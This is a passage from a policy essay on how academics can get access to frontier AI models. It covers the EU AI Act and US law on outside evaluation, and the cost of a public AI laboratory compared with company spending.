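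The EU's AI Act covers the models, but gives the right of access to the European Commission. If a developer has not supplied enough information, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, demand access to it, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026. A university researcher could be one of the experts, but would then be answering the Commission's questions, so the arrangement is closer to a medicines regulator's power to demand trial data than to academic freedom.

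A voluntary code that accompanies the AI Act covers outside access in more detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. This includes the models' written reasoning, where it exists, and versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those who test and publish responsibly. The written terms are close to what many academics want, but the companies still pick the evaluators, the code exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and the word "adequate" is open to interpretation.

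American state laws on frontier models mostly require companies to disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. They must also say how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but the law does not require them to use any. It protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company, but not if they report it to an outside evaluator such as METR. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which also gives academics no right to examine a model.

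Researchers who test models without permission have only patchy legal protection. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime law. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is unclear whether it covers studies of bias or bad advice, which aren't security research in the usual sense. In 2024 the US government also declined to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the copyright law against bypassing technical locks. It doubted that this law was the main obstacle, since companies can also block such research through their terms of service.

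A company can stop a researcher from examining its model by closing the researcher's account, without going to court. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues therefore asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith or suspend their accounts. They suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet the researchers, so that companies would not choose who tests their models. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. Companies already make similar promises to people who look for ordinary security flaws, and often pay them for finding one.

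## Whether a public AI laboratory could match company spending

Supporters of a public AI laboratory argue that governments could pay for one because they paid for CERN and the Webb telescope. A laboratory that trained models as good as OpenAI's or Google's would cost far more than CERN, probably over $10 billion a year, and would struggle to hire staff and buy chips even with that much money. Studying existing models is much cheaper, and a well-equipped university group could do a lot of it for about $15 million a year.

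### The costs compared

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) expect to spend up to $828 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, 2026). The last column of the table below shows how long these five companies would take, at that rate, to spend as much as each project costs.

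| Project | Period | Cost | Time for the five companies to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas computing facility | 10 years, announced 2024 | $457 million | 5 hours |
| CERN, contributions from governments | 2026 | $1.5 billion | 16 hours |
| US National AI Research Resource, as proposed in 2023 | 6 years | $2.6 billion | Just over a day |
| Large Hadron Collider, construction | Mid-1990s to 2008 | $7.6 billion | 3 days |
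| James Webb Space Telescope | Lifetime, launched 2021 | About $10 billion | 4 days |
| EU fund for AI "gigafactories" | Announced 2025 | About $23 billion | 10 days |
| Centre for Future Generations' "CERN for AI", as proposed in 2024 | 3 years | About $36 billion | 16 days |
| Baldi's "AI telescope", as proposed in 2024 | No fixed period | Over $100 billion | 6 weeks |
| The five companies' capital spending | 2026 | Up to $828 billion | 1 year |

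The conversions use $1.15 to the euro and 0.8524 Swiss francs to the dollar. The franc rate is from 3 December, as reported in *Schweizer Franken gibt gegenüber dem US-Dollar angesichts hawkischer Fed-Wetten weiter nach* (2026). The annual figure for CERN leaves out its income from other sources. The construction cost, from an older CERN page, includes CERN's staff but not the roughly 1 billion francs that other institutions spent on the detectors. That cost and Baldi's figure for Webb are not adjusted for inflation, but even if doubled, each would equal less than nine days of company spending.

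Baldi's $100 billion equals about 67 years of government contributions to CERN, but it has shrunk relative to company spending since he proposed it. Figures in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) imply that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $250 billion in 2024, so $100 billion was then nearly five months of their spending. They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, when the same sum would equal about seven weeks of spending. If they reach $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald thinks likely, it would equal about five weeks.

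*Building the AI-Forward Research University*, a Boston Consulting Group article by Kothari, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls the Texas facility the largest commitment to academic computing in American history. It says a single big technology company spends that much in "a matter of weeks". This greatly overstates the time, since Microsoft spends that much, $457 million, in about a day.

These comparisons exaggerate what a public laboratory would need. Companies use much of their equipment to serve customers, and some of it has little to do with AI. About a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was outside its cloud business. And a public laboratory would have to match only one leading developer, not five companies.

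It is hard to say what that would cost, because developers rarely publish their training costs. Baldi cites a rumour that GPT-4 cost over $100 million and says costs seem to rise tenfold with each generation. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated slower growth of about 2.4 times a year, which would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Companies also spend heavily on work other than the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of models it released. A laboratory that could afford only the final run would be unable to test its methods first.

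In a 2024 proposal for the Centre for Future Generations, Juijn and colleagues costed a laboratory more fully. They wanted 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, so that Europe could compete by 2026. They estimated €13 billion for the chips, €5 billion for the connections between them, and €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling. Three years of staff, energy and other operating costs would bring the total to €31.5 billion. The biggest companies have roughly tripled their spending since 2024, so a laboratory of that size would probably now be well behind them.

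Governments could still afford a larger public laboratory if they treated it as an emergency. EU countries jointly borrowed more than €700 billion during the COVID-19 pandemic. Baldi says the laboratory could cost as much as $1 trillion over one or two decades, or $50 billion to $100 billion a year. The upper figure is slightly more than SpaceX plans to spend in 2026, so a public laboratory with that budget might keep up with one developer. It would also be more than ten times NSF's entire annual budget.

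### Competing for staff and chips

No company is competing with CERN to find the next particle, so CERN can still make the discovery if an accelerator takes longer than planned. Its Council approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, and the machine started in September 2008. An AI laboratory that took 14 years to open would be too late to study the models that had worried its founders. Baldi therefore wants quick decisions throughout the project's life. Those would be hard to reconcile with the treaty among many governments that Hoos and Irgens would use to protect a laboratory's independence.

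A public laboratory would also have to compete with OpenAI and Google for staff. Kothari and colleagues report that AI researchers at large technology firms can earn from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year, while assistant professors have base salaries of $120,000 to $150,000. Juijn and colleagues budget an average of €500,000 a year for each of 3,000 staff. Some scientists would accept lower pay for the freedom to publish, but the engineers who run huge clusters of chips have less reason to. Juijn and colleagues expect the head of infrastructure would have to come from a big technology company, because few people elsewhere have built anything comparable.

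Money does not guarantee chips either. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in purchase commitments, including agreements for equipment and energy. A new laboratory would have to compete for supplies with companies like these, which ordered years earlier.

### Equipment that ages quickly

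The Large Hadron Collider should restart in mid-2030 after its current upgrade. CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* says it will then run for at least another decade, so it will still be operating more than 30 years after it first started. Alphabet generally expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years, although its data centres can last up to 40. Kothari and colleagues warn that a $100 million cluster could be obsolete within three years.

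In Juijn and colleagues' plan, chips and the connections between them cost €18 billion. Replacing them every three to six years would cost between €3 billion and €6 billion a year, or two to five times governments' total annual contributions to CERN.

A collider has large running costs too. According to an older CERN page, running the Large Hadron Collider takes about 80% of the organisation's annual budget. But the collider is still the most powerful in the world after 18 years, whereas nobody could train a competitive model on a cluster from 2020. Juijn and colleagues suggest that if a public AI laboratory failed, it could rent its machines to companies and academics. Older chips would also remain useful if the laboratory was willing to study existing models rather than train the newest ones.

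### How open the laboratory could be

CERN's members lose little from its duty to publish, because results such as the mass of the Higgs boson can't be sold or used in cyberattacks. Publishing a frontier model's weights would give away something that is worth a lot of money and that criminals could misuse.

Juijn and colleagues would therefore divide the laboratory into two tiers. Most research would have light security and open results. The second tier would have protection against cybercrime gangs, disloyal employees and, in some respects, leading state hackers. It would hold any model that passed a threshold for dangerous abilities, some defensive technology, and a unit that assessed the risks of AI from both inside and outside the laboratory.

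This seems sensible for security, but it could exclude the academics who most need access. A researcher studying how a model explains its answers could work in the open tier, but one testing whether the laboratory's best model would help someone build a weapon would probably need clearance and might not be able to publish the details.

Supporters of openness can point to a 2024 review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which found too little evidence to justify substantial restrictions on models with public weights but left room for restricting more capable models later. A laboratory keeps more options by delaying publication, because it cannot take weights back once they are public.

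The laboratory would also have a financial reason for secrecy. Juijn and colleagues say that if the EU borrowed to build the laboratory, it would need a solid repayment plan, so the laboratory would have to be designed to pay for itself. That would create the same conflict of interest as Baldi's suggestion of selling access to the models.

### What it costs to study a model instead

Most of these difficulties come from trying to lead. Academics who only want to find out what AI models do, and why, can often start with a model whose weights are already public. Juijn and colleagues' prices allow a rough estimate of the cost:

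1. Equipment and buildings in their plan come to about €122,500 per superchip. Three years of energy and other operations add €12,500, for a total of €135,000.
2. Each superchip has about 370 gigabytes of fast memory. A very large open model, with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes. Four superchips could therefore run it, at a cost of €540,000 over three years.
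3. Training the whole model further takes roughly 16 times as much memory. A group with 64 superchips could do this, for about €8.6 million.
4. Twenty staff at €500,000 a year would cost €30 million over the same period.

The total is about €39 million, or $15 million a year, roughly 1/800 of the proposed laboratory's cost. A small buyer would pay more per chip, but a university would pay most of its staff much less than €500,000. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of three without changing the conclusion.

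Many studies need much less. A researcher can pay a hosting company to run the model, often for a couple of dollars per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). At that price, a million answers of a thousand tokens each would cost about $2,000.

A middle course is to train a smaller model from scratch. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model. They published its weights, training code and versions saved during training, and documented the data. Given the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, the final training run would probably have cost $10 million to $20 million at commercial rental prices for computing.

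| Approach | Rough cost | What researchers can find out | What they still cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question a hosted open model | Thousands of dollars per study | How often it gives false, biased or dangerous answers | What happens inside it |
| Run and retrain a large open model | $15 million a year | Whether a method for detecting deception works, and how easily further training removes safeguards | Usually, which training data caused a behaviour |
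| Train a smaller model | $10–20 million for the final run | How a behaviour depends on the data, and when it appears | Whether much larger models behave the same way |
| Train a frontier model | Probably over $10 billion a year | Which abilities and dangers appear first in the most capable models | What a company's own model did inside the company |

Even Baldi's laboratory would not have OpenAI's records, so academics would still need access to OpenAI. That access would cost governments much less than $100 billion, but it would need the company's consent or a law requiring it.

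Open models would be a poor substitute if they were far behind the frontier. Kothari and colleagues report that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences, and several Chinese developers publish their models' weights. A small gap on this leaderboard does not rule out a large one in other abilities, such as hacking. Still, Juijn and colleagues accept that if open models keep up with the best closed ones, a public laboratory should build on them instead of repeating the work.

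Baldi's case is stronger for dangers that appear only in the most capable models. If academics have to wait for an open model with the same ability, companies may have been using theirs for months by then. Academics who rely on open models also depend on companies or governments to keep publishing weights, because the models they already have will slowly become less relevant.

### What governments have built so far

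The Texas facility is the most advanced of the American plans. Its supercomputer, Horizon, entered production in 2026 with roughly 100 times the AI performance of Frontera, until then the country's leading academic machine. It has about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, enough for around 30 groups of the size estimated above but only 1% of what Juijn and colleagues thought a competitive laboratory would need. Researchers apply for time on it, much as astronomers do for telescopes, so academics choose the research questions.

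The National AI Research Resource would give US academics computing power, data and models. A federal task force proposed it in January 2023, but Congress had not passed a law establishing it by the end of 2025. NSF has run a pilot since January 2024, partly with gifts from companies. Nvidia offered technology worth $30 million, and Microsoft offered $20 million in computing credits. Academics propose their own projects under the pilot, though a donor could stop contributing. In September 2025 NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre for up to $35 million, which would pay for coordination but little computing.

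New York's Empire AI probably gives universities the most direct say over a machine. Ten universities and research institutes share it, and it has more than $500 million in public and private funding and over 320 active users. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is a national programme for using AI in science. In July 2026 the department selected the programme's first 278 projects for award negotiations, and universities lead 168 of them. The programme will probably help people who use AI to study fusion or materials more than people who study AI itself.

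Europe's plans are larger but less certain. The €20 billion fund that von der Leyen announced in February 2025 is for up to five gigafactories, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. Private investors would pay for much of this. Under rules the Commission proposed in July 2025, the EU would cover at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating countries would have to contribute at least as much as the EU. In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations expects the EU to control only the share of computing time that public money has bought.

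The Centre for Future Generations wants RAISE, the Commission's scheme for AI in science, to become the main user of that public share. RAISE would be independent of the Commission and have its own research teams at a central site. The teams could start work in rented data centres before the gigafactories were ready. The Commission has been more cautious. It started a pilot with €107 million in November 2025 and added contributions from companies in October 2026.

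Hoos and Irgens object that none of this gives scientists the representation they have on CERN's Council. October's open letter to EU leaders still called for flagship institutions. Unless governments agree to something closer to CERN, European academics who want to use a gigafactory will probably have to apply for part of the public share of a machine that private investors partly own.
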